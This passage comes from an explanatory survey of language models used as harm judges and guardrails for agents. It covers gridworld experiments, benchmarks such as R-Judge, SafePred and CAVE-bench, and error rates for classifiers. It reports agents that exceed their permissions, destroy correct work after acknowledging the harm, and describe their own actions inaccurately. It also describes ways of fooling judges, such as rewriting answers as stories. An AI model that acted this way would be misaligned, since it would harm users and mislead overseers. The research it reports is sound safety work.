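Suppose the description includes the relevant facts in 90 per cent of harmful cases, the prediction identifies the harm in 80 per cent of those, and the model rates a correctly predicted harm as serious 95 per cent of the time. The robot then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68 per cent, of harms. Perfect ratings would raise this only to 72 per cent, because the other 28 per cent are missed in the description or the prediction, before the model rates them.

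### A vase on the shortest path

In *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, Wang (2024) tested the last two steps in a small gridworld, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The agent gets a reward of 100 for picking up a key and reaching an exit door, and loses a little reward at each step. A vase stands on the shortest path. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q for every state and action and corrects the estimates by trial and error.

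Wang specified in advance that the vase breaks when the agent enters its square. Wang prompted GPT-3.5 to answer as "a socially and morally aware person" and rate this event from −10 to 10. GPT-3.5 rated it −3, and this score was added to the agent's reward whenever it hit the vase. Before each move, the agent also looked up the ratings of items in the neighbouring squares. If an item had a negative rating n, the agent avoided it with probability |n|/10, which was 30 per cent for a vase.

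After training had converged, ordinary Q-learning hit the vase 215 times over 300 evaluation episodes. The agent with GPT-3.5's ratings never hit it.

This study is early and small, and it provides little evidence about unforeseen side effects. Wang had already listed the vase and written down what would happen to it, so GPT-3.5 supplied only the number. A designer who entered −3 by hand should have got the same result.

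### Ten vases or one death

In Wang's second world, one route to the exit goes through ten vases and the other kills a person. GPT-3.5 rated each broken vase at −3 and the death at −10. Ignoring the small loss at each step, the totals are

ten vases: 100 − 10 × 3 = 70

one death: 100 − 10 = 90

An agent that maximizes the total score kills the person. A better language model wouldn't solve this, because it couldn't score a death below −10, the lowest score on the scale. As long as a broken vase scores −3, four of them outweigh a death. If the scale went down to −100, a death could outweigh ten vases but not 34. If the designer wants no number of vases to justify a death, no finite score is low enough, and the agent needs a constraint.

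Wang's solution was to compare whole outcomes. After every ten episodes, the algorithm picks two past runs at random, lists what the agent hit in each, and prompts GPT-3.5 to choose the better result. It then raises the Q value of every action in the chosen run by a small percentage. The prompt has to describe a hypothetical scenario in which one of the two results will happen, because GPT-3.5 otherwise refuses to answer. GPT-3.5 chose ten broken vases over one death.

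Wang switched the comparisons on at evaluation episode 230. By episode 530, the agent hadn't killed the person in any of the last ten evaluation episodes. However, Wang's account of how the test began is inconsistent. Wang writes that the agent at first went through the vases in almost every run, although the scores favoured the other route.

Comparisons rank two outcomes without measuring the difference between them, so they can't show whether the task is worth either one. They also depend on which runs the algorithm picks. If the agent takes the vase route in 10 per cent of its runs, two random runs will include one of each route only 18 per cent of the time. If it never takes the vase route, it can't learn that this route is better. Q-learning also keeps moving the agent's estimates back towards 70 and 90, so the comparisons have to keep counteracting it.

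### Showering in public

In a third test, the agent could go to a shower, a hamburger and a change of clothes on its way to the exit. When the prompt to GPT-3.5 described a public setting, the model's ratings led the agent to go to the hamburger but avoid the shower and the clothes. When the prompt described a private setting, the agent went to all three.

The judge adapted to the context only because the prompt supplied it. The test also shows that a favourable rating can cause side effects. The agent's only task was to reach the exit, but GPT-3.5 had rated eating and taking a shower as appropriate, and the algorithm turned those ratings into rewards. A designer who only wants to prevent harm could set all positive ratings to zero.

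Wang also asked 15 people to rate the five events in the experiments. GPT-3.5's ratings matched the average or fell within the range of their answers, except for eating in public. GPT-3.5 had assumed a restaurant, while some of the people had pictured public transport, so a fuller description might have removed the disagreement. Fifteen people are too few to show whose values the ratings reflect.

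### From text games to software tools

Researchers had used language models as moral judges before Wang's study. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a test from 25 text adventure games, in which the player types commands and the game describes what happens. They spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking the morally relevant events. They rated the severity of each harmful event from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

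The researchers judged harm with RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained on everyday moral examples. Its input was only the word "I" followed by the proposed command, with no description of the situation, so "I open the window" would get the same rating whether or not a vase stood on the sill. If the rating passed a threshold, the veto subtracted 10 from the action's Q value, which in effect banned it. The researchers compared this with a penalty of 0.5 for each immoral action, and repeated both tests with the correct labels in place of RoBERTa's ratings.

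| Use of the judgment | Total severity of immoral actions per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, RoBERTa | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Veto, RoBERTa | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, correct labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Veto, correct labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

RoBERTa's veto reduced immoral behaviour by 39 per cent with hardly any loss of progress. (The paper's text also says 64 per cent, which doesn't match its table.) The penalty did less even with correct labels, probably because an action's reward could still exceed the penalty. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a penalty has a basic advantage because it comes after the action and can take the consequences into account, and they suggest combining the two. Because the agents completed less than 4 per cent of the games, the results don't show how a veto would affect an agent capable of long plans.

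The results also depend on the question the judge answers. The researchers tried a version of RoBERTa that rated how pleasant a situation was instead of whether an action was wrong. It allowed more immoral behaviour overall, with a total severity of 2.44, but the severity from the gravest actions fell from 0.054 to 0.040.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes MACHIAVELLI, a later set of text games with labels for three kinds of bad behaviour: violations of 13 moral rules, disutility (roughly, a loss of wellbeing) and power-seeking. The benchmark measures power through physical energy, money, influence on others' wellbeing and social influence. An agent could therefore score badly for accumulating power even if it broke none of the moral rules.

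ToolEmu tests agents that use software tools. According to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), its users make harmless requests that leave out something important, as Alice does when she forgets to mention the vase. A language model simulates the tools and invents situations in which the omission is likely to matter. A second model-based component then checks the agent's actions for harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu has 144 test cases and 36 toolkits, and takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real test environment. But human reviewers confirmed only 68.8 per cent of the failures it found as real risks.

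*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tests language models as judges of harm, the role one played in ToolEmu's tests of agents. It contains 569 records of agents at work, some of them from ToolEmu, and people labeled each one safe or unsafe. In one record, a user who is leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent also turns off the security cameras. The model being tested reads the record, writes an analysis of the risks and then judges whether the agent acted safely.

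GPT-4o did best of the 11 models, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harms and false alarms) of 74 per cent. One of its failures shows why prediction is a separate step. An agent posted a link to a file on Twitter and let anyone edit the file instead of only comment on it. The record included all of this, but GPT-4o didn't work out what could happen as a result. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) found a similar gap in models that call a destructive command dangerous when asked but miss the danger when the command appears in a record of an agent's actions.

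R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes harm after an agent has acted. *StepGuard* (2026) still uses R-Judge, but also uses TS-Bench, in which the model sees the history and a proposed tool call and judges the call before it runs.

### Predicting effects before the agent acts

A judge that considers only the present situation will miss delayed harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to set up a Python project. The agent changes the version of Python that the whole system uses, and the project runs. Other programs that relied on the old version then stop working, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

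SafePred tries to predict such effects before an action runs:

1. A language model turns written safety rules into a list of policies.
2. For each proposed action, a language model receives a text version of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, the policies and up to seven recent steps.
3. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, such as an obstacle that the agent couldn't undo.
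4. It lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is low enough, the action runs. If not, the agent receives the prediction as feedback and revises its action and its plan.

On OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o complied with the policies in 99 per cent of tasks when it used SafePred, up from 87 per cent without a guardrail. It also completed 35 per cent of the tasks, up from 22 per cent. HarmonyGuard, which judges actions without predicting their later effects, achieved 93 per cent compliance.

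The evidence on delayed harm is much more limited. Without a guardrail, the agent complied in 93.2 per cent of the tasks with long-term risks. The published percentages are consistent with there being 44 such tasks, so SafePred had only about three violations to prevent. A language model also judged whether the agent had complied.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied how predictions are used in decisions. They either let agents consult predictions as optional advice or used the predictions to veto actions. The table shows how well the agents kept within their permissions in office-style software tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

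| Agent's model | No predictions | Advice | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Advice made two of the agents slightly less safe. The agents asked for advice in fewer than half of these tasks. They usually changed their next action after receiving it, but seldom replaced an unsafe action with a safe one. In one run, an agent treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further.

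The veto made all four agents safer in the software tasks, but GLM's task completion fell from 85.7 to 77.3. In simulated household tasks, the veto increased the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20 to 33 per cent. The other three agents did worse than with no predictions, some slightly and some clearly.

Predicting risks further ahead was harder. Several models missed many more risky actions beyond the first step, even though their overall accuracy held up. This can happen because most steps are safe. If 5 steps in 100 are risky, a model that calls every step safe is right 95 per cent of the time but misses all 5 risky steps.

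Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions that the Qwen agent received. In one test, they kept each decision to block or allow an action but replaced the explanation with irrelevant text. The safety score rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. This suggests that the safety came mostly from the blocking, while the explanations helped the agent find another way to do its task. When the researchers reversed the risk predictions, safety rose to 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few opportunities to break a rule.

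Better prediction alone didn't solve the problem either, because knowing the effect of one action doesn't prevent a violation several steps later. When the researchers ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment and gave the agent feedback based on the actual result, its safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions.

The veto also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as running without predictions in the software tasks, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) identifies the computation needed for a language model to look ahead before every action as a weakness of existing systems.

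### Do causal models predict side effects better?

A robot could instead predict consequences with a forward model trained on records of actions and their results. An unstructured forward model uses one neural network to predict the whole next state. A causal model has a small network for each variable and learns which other variables affect that one. An action sets the value of one variable, and the effects spread to the variables that depend on it.

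Suppose a robot has seen the effects of opening a window and of opening a door, but has never opened both together. If a causal model has learned that each adds to the draught and that a strong draught topples the vase, it can combine these facts to predict the effect of opening both. An unstructured model might first need an example of both being open.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) compared the two kinds of model in seven artificial worlds with 10 or 20 variables. A planner simulated each of six possible actions for three steps, discarded those that led to an unsafe state, and did nothing if none were left. In the scores below, 0 means as few safety violations as a planner that knows the world's true rules, and 1 means as many as a planner that assumes its actions change nothing.

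| Test | Causal model | Best unstructured model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action changes one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action changes two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action changes one | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables, action changes two | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The first difference is small enough to be due to chance. The causal model's advantage was clearer when an action changed two variables at once, which never happened in the training data. But a causal model given the true graph of causes still scored 0.24 in the first test, so having that graph wasn't enough to match the ideal planner.

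These worlds suited the causal model because they had the same kind of structure as the model. Madapathi didn't test language models. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement after finding that the original model had learned no causal links.

The causal model also did well only when its variables were the ones the actions changed. When it had to generate its own variables, it scored 0.68 in the 10-variable worlds and 0.90 in the 20-variable worlds, worse than every unstructured model. The fields of a database could serve as the variables, but in Alice's house somebody would have to name the draught and the vase, much as somebody had to list broken vases as a feature for RLSP.

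## How accurate are language models' harm judgments, and do agents act on them?

To test a harm judge, researchers compare its outputs with human labels on a set of harmful and safe cases. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the judge classifies as safe, and the false positive rate is the share of safe cases that it classifies as harmful. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish these errors, although their consequences differ. A robot wrongly allowed to walk through Alice's vase breaks it, while a robot wrongly stopped from crossing an empty room wastes some time.

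### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose Alice's robot takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 10 would do damage, and a judge checks every one. The judge misses 5 per cent of harmful actions and flags 2 per cent of safe ones:

harmful actions flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

safe actions flagged = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

About 95 per cent of the alarms are false, even though both error rates are small, because there are 999 safe actions for every harmful one. In general,

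share of alarms that are real = h(1 − FNR) / [h(1 − FNR) + (1 − h)FPR]

where h is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. In some test sets, half the cases are harmful. On such a set, 98 per cent of the same judge's alarms would be real, which says very little about how often the robot would stop for nothing in Alice's house.

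False alarms can also lead to missed harm if a person has to review them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), fixed rules score a software agent's clear-cut actions, and a language model scores the ambiguous ones from 0 to 100. Actions that score above a threshold go to a person for approval. With a lower threshold, the system itself clears fewer dangerous actions, but the person has more requests to review. The paper models the person's fatigue, so a lower threshold can let more harm through because the chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many requests the person has already handled.

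### Judging harmful text

Most tests of harm judges use text, usually a chatbot's answer to a request. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available models built to detect harmful answers. They took 100 answers, half of them labelled harmful by a majority of three human annotators. A language model then rewrote each answer as a list, a news report or a story without changing its meaning. People labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched in at least 99 per cent of cases.

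The story versions changed the judges' answers much more than the people's:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | As a story | Safe answers flagged: original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench judge missed three times as many harmful answers when they were written as stories, but its accuracy fell only from 83 to 75 per cent because it also flagged fewer safe ones. The story style seems to have made three of the judges more likely to call any answer safe. There were only 50 harmful answers, so each counts for 2 percentage points, and WildGuard's higher miss rate amounts to six missed answers instead of one. Rewriting the answers as lists slightly improved all four judges' accuracy. Text written to deceive a judge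 can have a much larger effect, and in some tests a judge called every harmful answer safe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on much harder material. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four chatbots, both in plain form and with techniques for getting round the chatbots' safeguards. They used one judge to screen the answers, then had people label 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. The people judged only 1,437 of these (22 per cent) to be harmful. The low base rate of harmful answers probably explains much of this. Some of the techniques make thousands of attempts per request, and most of the answers are harmless, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms.

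The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced set of 2,746 labelled answers. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and their accuracy varied with the chatbot and the technique. For example, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45 per cent of one chatbot's answers to plain requests and 58 per cent of another's. Moving the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't solve the problem.

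This result looks worse than it would on ordinary text because of how the researchers chose the answers. The screening judge had flagged every answer in the balanced set, so it would score exactly 50 per cent. Any judge that tends to make the same mistakes would score close to that. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the screening judge missed, because people didn't label the answers it had cleared.

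The study does show that different judges share mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54 to 17 per cent on the answers that all the other judges got wrong. For some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. A vote among several judges therefore gives less protection than if their errors were independent. Three judges that each missed 10 per cent of harms would all miss only 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent, but 10 per cent if they missed the same cases.

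### What judges disagree about

Without human labels, researchers can still check whether judges agree with one another and with themselves. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge a chatbot's responses to about 350 requests. Most requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for a decision about a person, such as whether to hire them. The rest concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every response, including whether it was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it gave warnings.

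The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of agreement when one answer is very common. Two judges that each call 95 per cent of answers safe at random will agree 90.5 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. These are the values for the English answers:

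| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Is it a refusal? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges gave the same answer about whether advice was safe 74 per cent of the time, which is no more than chance would predict. They disagreed partly about what a chatbot should be allowed to do. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe, saying that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while GPT-4o-mini rated it all safe.

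The same judge could also change its rating when the advice was reworded or translated. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had the advice rewritten in ten ways, for example more formally or with the conclusion first. Each judge's agreement with itself about safety across these versions ranged from an alpha of 0.08 to 0.65. They also translated every answer into five languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the Hindi version of one answer unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

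Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini was better at detecting appropriate content than omissions. This weakness would matter for side effects, where the problem may be a check that the robot didn't make or a vase that its plan doesn't mention. But the study had no human labels, so it measures consistency and can't show which judge was right, or whether judges that agreed about violence were accurate.

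### Judging what an agent does

A chatbot's answer can count as harmful text even if it could never hurt anyone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled answers by whether the chatbot tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful. The harm of an agent's action depends on its effects, and the same words can describe a harmless action or a harmful one. Deleting a folder may be routine if the user owns it and has a copy, but very damaging if a colleague is still using it.

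*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests for this problem by presenting each of 50 situations with four different sets of permissions, so a judge can't do well just by learning which operations sound dangerous. R-Judge, described earlier, also tests judges on records of agents' actions, but far more of the evidence on judges' errors comes from tests on text.

People don't always agree about actions either. *Task Success Is Not Enough* had three people review 106 changes that an agent might make to shared data, to check its list of authorised changes. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority for yes or no. For the rest, the majority answer matched the benchmark's label 92 per cent of the time. A judge's accuracy on the 28 changes without a clear majority depends on whose answer the researchers treat as correct.

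Anthropic has published error rates for a judge that reviews real agents. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can delete files, run commands and change other systems. In what Anthropic calls auto mode, a model-based classifier decides whether to allow these actions, instead of the user approving them one by one. The blog gu-log (2026) reports the company's figures for the classifier's first stage and for the full system:

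| Test | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full system raises far fewer false alarms than the first stage alone but misses more harm. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, the first stage catches 9.3 of them and raises 849 false alarms, while the full system catches 8.3 and raises 40. We would expect this if the later stage rechecks the first stage's alarms and dismisses some real ones.

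Whether the first stage alone or the full system is safer depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a person reviews every alarm. With the first stage alone, the reviewer has 858 alarms to read, and if they grow tired and recognise only half the real ones, 4.7 harmful actions are prevented. With the full system, the reviewer has only 48, and if they recognise 95 per cent of the real ones, 7.9 are prevented.

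The 17 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. By a standard calculation, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent, and it could be much higher for other kinds of action. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which the system failed to stop 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's permissions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. The testers had deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, for example in tasks that involved cleaning up old branches of code. Another language model labelled the actions, with some human checking. The two miss rates come from different mixtures of cases, so they are compatible, but neither can serve as the classifier's general error rate. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for several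 of its plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard of comparison. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people who saw a conventional approval prompt allowed 66 of 120 unsafe requests from agents. A chronological log of the facts reduced this to 39, and arranging the facts to show the consequences reduced it to 29, although the difference between 39 and 29 could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7 per cent with the conventional prompt to 85.8 per cent with the fullest display. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which suggests that many of their mistakes were due to facts missing from the prompt.

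### Damage from harmless requests

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did something the user hadn't intended. It reports that one agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server, and that another tried to change the structure of a live database. Nobody had asked for anything harmful, and the company attributes the incidents to the model being overeager.

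In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such failures in agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, a user asks for a new account with limited privileges on a server. The agent turns on password login for every account, which makes the whole server easier to break into.

Their system, AutoElicit, starts with an ordinary computer task and works in four steps:

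1. A language model proposes some harm that could plausibly occur during the task, and rewords the request slightly to make it more likely.
2. Other models check that the new wording is realistic, has a safe interpretation and doesn't ask for the harm.
3. The agent carries out the request, and a judge reads a summary of what it did.
4. If the judge finds no harm, AutoElicit revises the wording and tries again, up to ten times.

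The researchers prepared 361 such starting points from 66 tasks. For operating system tasks, they found a wording that led Claude Haiku 4.5 to cause harm from 72.5 per cent of the starting points, and OpenAI's Operator from 81.6 per cent. On a smaller sample, the figure for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 was 85 per cent. Vague requests to clean something up were a common cause, because the agents deleted too much.

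These figures don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording, and then searched for a wording that did. A safe result with one wording therefore gives little assurance that a similar request will be safe. When the researchers tried 117 wordings that had led to harm three times on each of seven other agents, between 35 and 54 per cent of the wordings led to harm at least once, depending on the agent.

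The judge's mistakes also affect these results. Human reviewers upheld 79.5 per cent of the harm flags they checked, and they found no harm in 98 per cent of a sample of 50 runs that the judge had cleared. Jones and colleagues call the first figure a true positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were correct, because it covers only flagged runs. In one set of high-severity tests with Claude Opus 4.5, the judge flagged harm for 93 per cent of the starting points, while reviewers confirmed it for only 57 per cent.

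### Damage the agent could have foreseen

The tests with AutoElicit don't establish whether the agents knew they were doing something harmful. An agent that changes the login settings for everyone may have misunderstood the request. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this question in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* by recording what an agent has found out before it acts.

Their benchmark, CAVE-bench, has 365 tasks in which an agent has either completed work correctly or inherited work with evidence that it is correct. A message or file then falsely blames this work for a later problem. The agent can't disprove the accusation because the evidence that would settle it is on a system the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

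In one task, a senior colleague blames a website's security certificate for a fault and asks the agent to fix it. The files show that the certificate is approved and has no replacement. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, then removed it. A program measures the damage by replaying 60 connections to the site, which all succeed with the certificate in place and all fail without it.

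Mao and colleagues tested 14 models in Claude Code. The agents damaged correct work in anywhere from 12.5 per cent of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1 per cent (MiniMax-M2.7). The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the damaging change. The stronger models caused less damage overall, but a larger share of it came after they had cited evidence supporting the work, as happened in 59 per cent of Claude Opus 5's damaging runs.

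Recognising the evidence did make a difference. Claude Sonnet 5 made full use of the evidence in 93 per cent of its runs and did damage in 8 per cent of those. Its overall damage rate implies that it did damage in roughly seven out of ten of the remaining runs. Because strong models nearly always find the evidence, most of the damage they do tends to come after they have found it. The division between these two groups of runs is approximate, because another language model judged whether an agent had used the evidence, and it matched experts' labels in 88 per cent of the runs they checked. The damage rates are more reliable because they come from the replay.

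The agent's response depended on the source of the accusation. When the accusation appeared in the project's own files, the agent accepted the blame and made the destructive change in 39.7 per cent of runs. Accusations from someone in authority led to more damage than any other form of pressure, including claims of urgency. Agents also used the evidence less when they had just completed the work themselves than when they had inherited it, although average damage was about 1 point lower on their own work.

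OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company said on 28 September 2026 it had shelved the model's October launch. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and it sometimes described its actions inaccurately. The press reports don't give failure rates or say whether the model would have judged its own actions harmful if asked.

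### Why judging and acting come apart

One explanation is that asking a model whether deleting a certificate is harmful directs its attention to harm. During a task, the model is told to fix a fault and has to think of the possible harm without being asked. This fits the earlier finding that models could call a command destructive when asked about it and still miss the danger in a record of an agent's work.

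Mao and colleagues' tests of possible remedies support this explanation. They added a written rule requiring the agent to present new, checkable evidence before deleting or reversing verified work. For two models, averaged over four agent programs, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9 to 13.2 per cent. The models hadn't changed, so they must already have been able to act on the evidence in many of the runs where they hadn't.

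Inattention doesn't explain the certificate case, because GPT-5.6 Sol had stated the consequence before it acted. Something else seems to have outweighed the harm. A model may learn to please the user or finish the job as well as to avoid damage, and if harm counts only as a penalty, a larger reward can outweigh it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a similar tension in GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become less prone to giving up before a task was complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, she thinks it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training an agent to persist could therefore make it more likely to overstep, but the published reports don't establish that this caused the problem.

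The agent may also think it has permission. A senior colleague who blames the certificate might know something that isn't in the files, so deferring to that person isn't absurd. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the colleague is right. If removing the certificate is worth 5 when it is faulty and −50 when it isn't, the expected value of removing it is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−50) = −6

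Leaving the certificate alone is worth 0. If the agent asks first, it will remove the certificate only when that is right, which is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 minus the loss from waiting for an answer. Asking is best if that loss is less than 4, and otherwise the agent should leave the certificate alone. On this account, the model's harm judgment may be sound, and the mistake is to treat a complaint as an instruction to delete.

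Some of the gap could arise even if an agent always acted on its judgment. A test covers one action at a time, while an agent makes many decisions during a long task. If it has 50 opportunities to do damage and independently recognises each one 99 per cent of the time, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent.

The program that runs the model also affects what the agent does. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27 per cent of runs in Claude Code and 43 per cent in another program, OpenCode, although it overlooked the evidence about equally often in both. MiniMax-M3 did less damage outside Claude Code. The programs give a model different tools and ways of handing work to other agents, so a test of the model's judgment alone can't predict how much damage it will do.

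Mao and colleagues also tried blocking destructive actions until the agent cited suitable evidence or the user confirmed the action a second time. This reduced the share of runs with damage to 11.9 per cent. The share fell to 10.8 per cent with a version that blocked the next irreversible action only after signs that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence. In all these tests, however, the accusation was false and the best response was to leave the work alone, so an agent that refused every correction would have scored perfectly. The researchers suggest adding true accusations, which would show how often each safeguard stops an agent from repairing a real fault.

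## Whose idea of harm does a language model carry?

Researchers measure a harm judge's errors against human labels, so the results depend on who supplied the labels. Suppose Alice's father, who lives with her, falls in the kitchen while she is out. He gets up, seems unhurt and asks the robot not to tell anyone. The robot plans to tell Alice when she comes home, and a language model has to judge whether that would be harmful. Telling her would betray his confidence, but it might get him to a doctor. Reasonable people disagree about this, and the model's verdict can change with its training text, the people who labelled examples for it, the principles its developer wrote and the wording of the prompt.

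### Four influences on one verdict

**Training text.** A language model first learns to predict text, and Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that it tends to reproduce the patterns that recur most often. If most of what it read about ageing parents praises the child who finds out in time, it will lean towards telling Alice, but if advice about privacy is more common, it will lean towards saying nothing. A model can also pick up prejudices from the text. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that language models share people's bias towards blaming driverless cars. A judge with a similar bias against robots might object to the robot telling Alice but not to a neighbour telling her.

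**Human labels.** Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers or of example situations. Raters who look after an elderly parent may approve of telling Alice when elderly raters do not.

A developer can also give the model written principles to follow. "Protect people's health" supports telling Alice, but "respect people's confidences" counts against it, so the verdict depends on which principle takes priority.

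A language model's judgment of harm can depend on how the prompt describes an act. "The robot tells Alice about her father's fall" and "The robot ignores an old man's request for privacy" describe the same act. Smaller changes can matter too. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up, because the way researchers presented the options had biased the answers.

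### Delphi, a model trained on crowd judgments

The influence of human labels is easiest to study in Delphi, because its developers released the training data. The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. Users typed in an everyday situation and got a short moral verdict. *Delphi* (2021), the paper that introduced it, gives an example of why such verdicts are difficult: helping a friend is generally good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not.

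In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of the work, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built Delphi from a language model already trained on common-sense questions. They chose this starting point because a model has to recognise that putting a coin in an electric socket is dangerous before it can judge the act wrong. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments, mostly by educated, white Americans working online.

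Training of this kind normally adjusts the model to minimize

−Σ ln p(jₙ | sₙ)

where sₙ is a description of a situation, jₙ is a person's judgment of it, and p is the probability the model gives to that judgment. Suppose 60 of 100 raters say it would be wrong to tell Alice about the fall. The sum is smallest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6, so it has learned to predict a poll of the raters. But if it then prints only its most probable answer, the other 40 raters have no effect.

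Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8 per cent of new examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. Delphi had an advantage in this test because it had trained on examples of the same kind. It also adjusted well to context, rating killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. In 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this, an added detail always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

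Other details also misled Delphi, which accepted "performing genocide" if it created jobs. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it okay to spend 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend 15 billion. Visitors to the website also got racist and sexist verdicts from Delphi, and the institute added a disclaimer within days.

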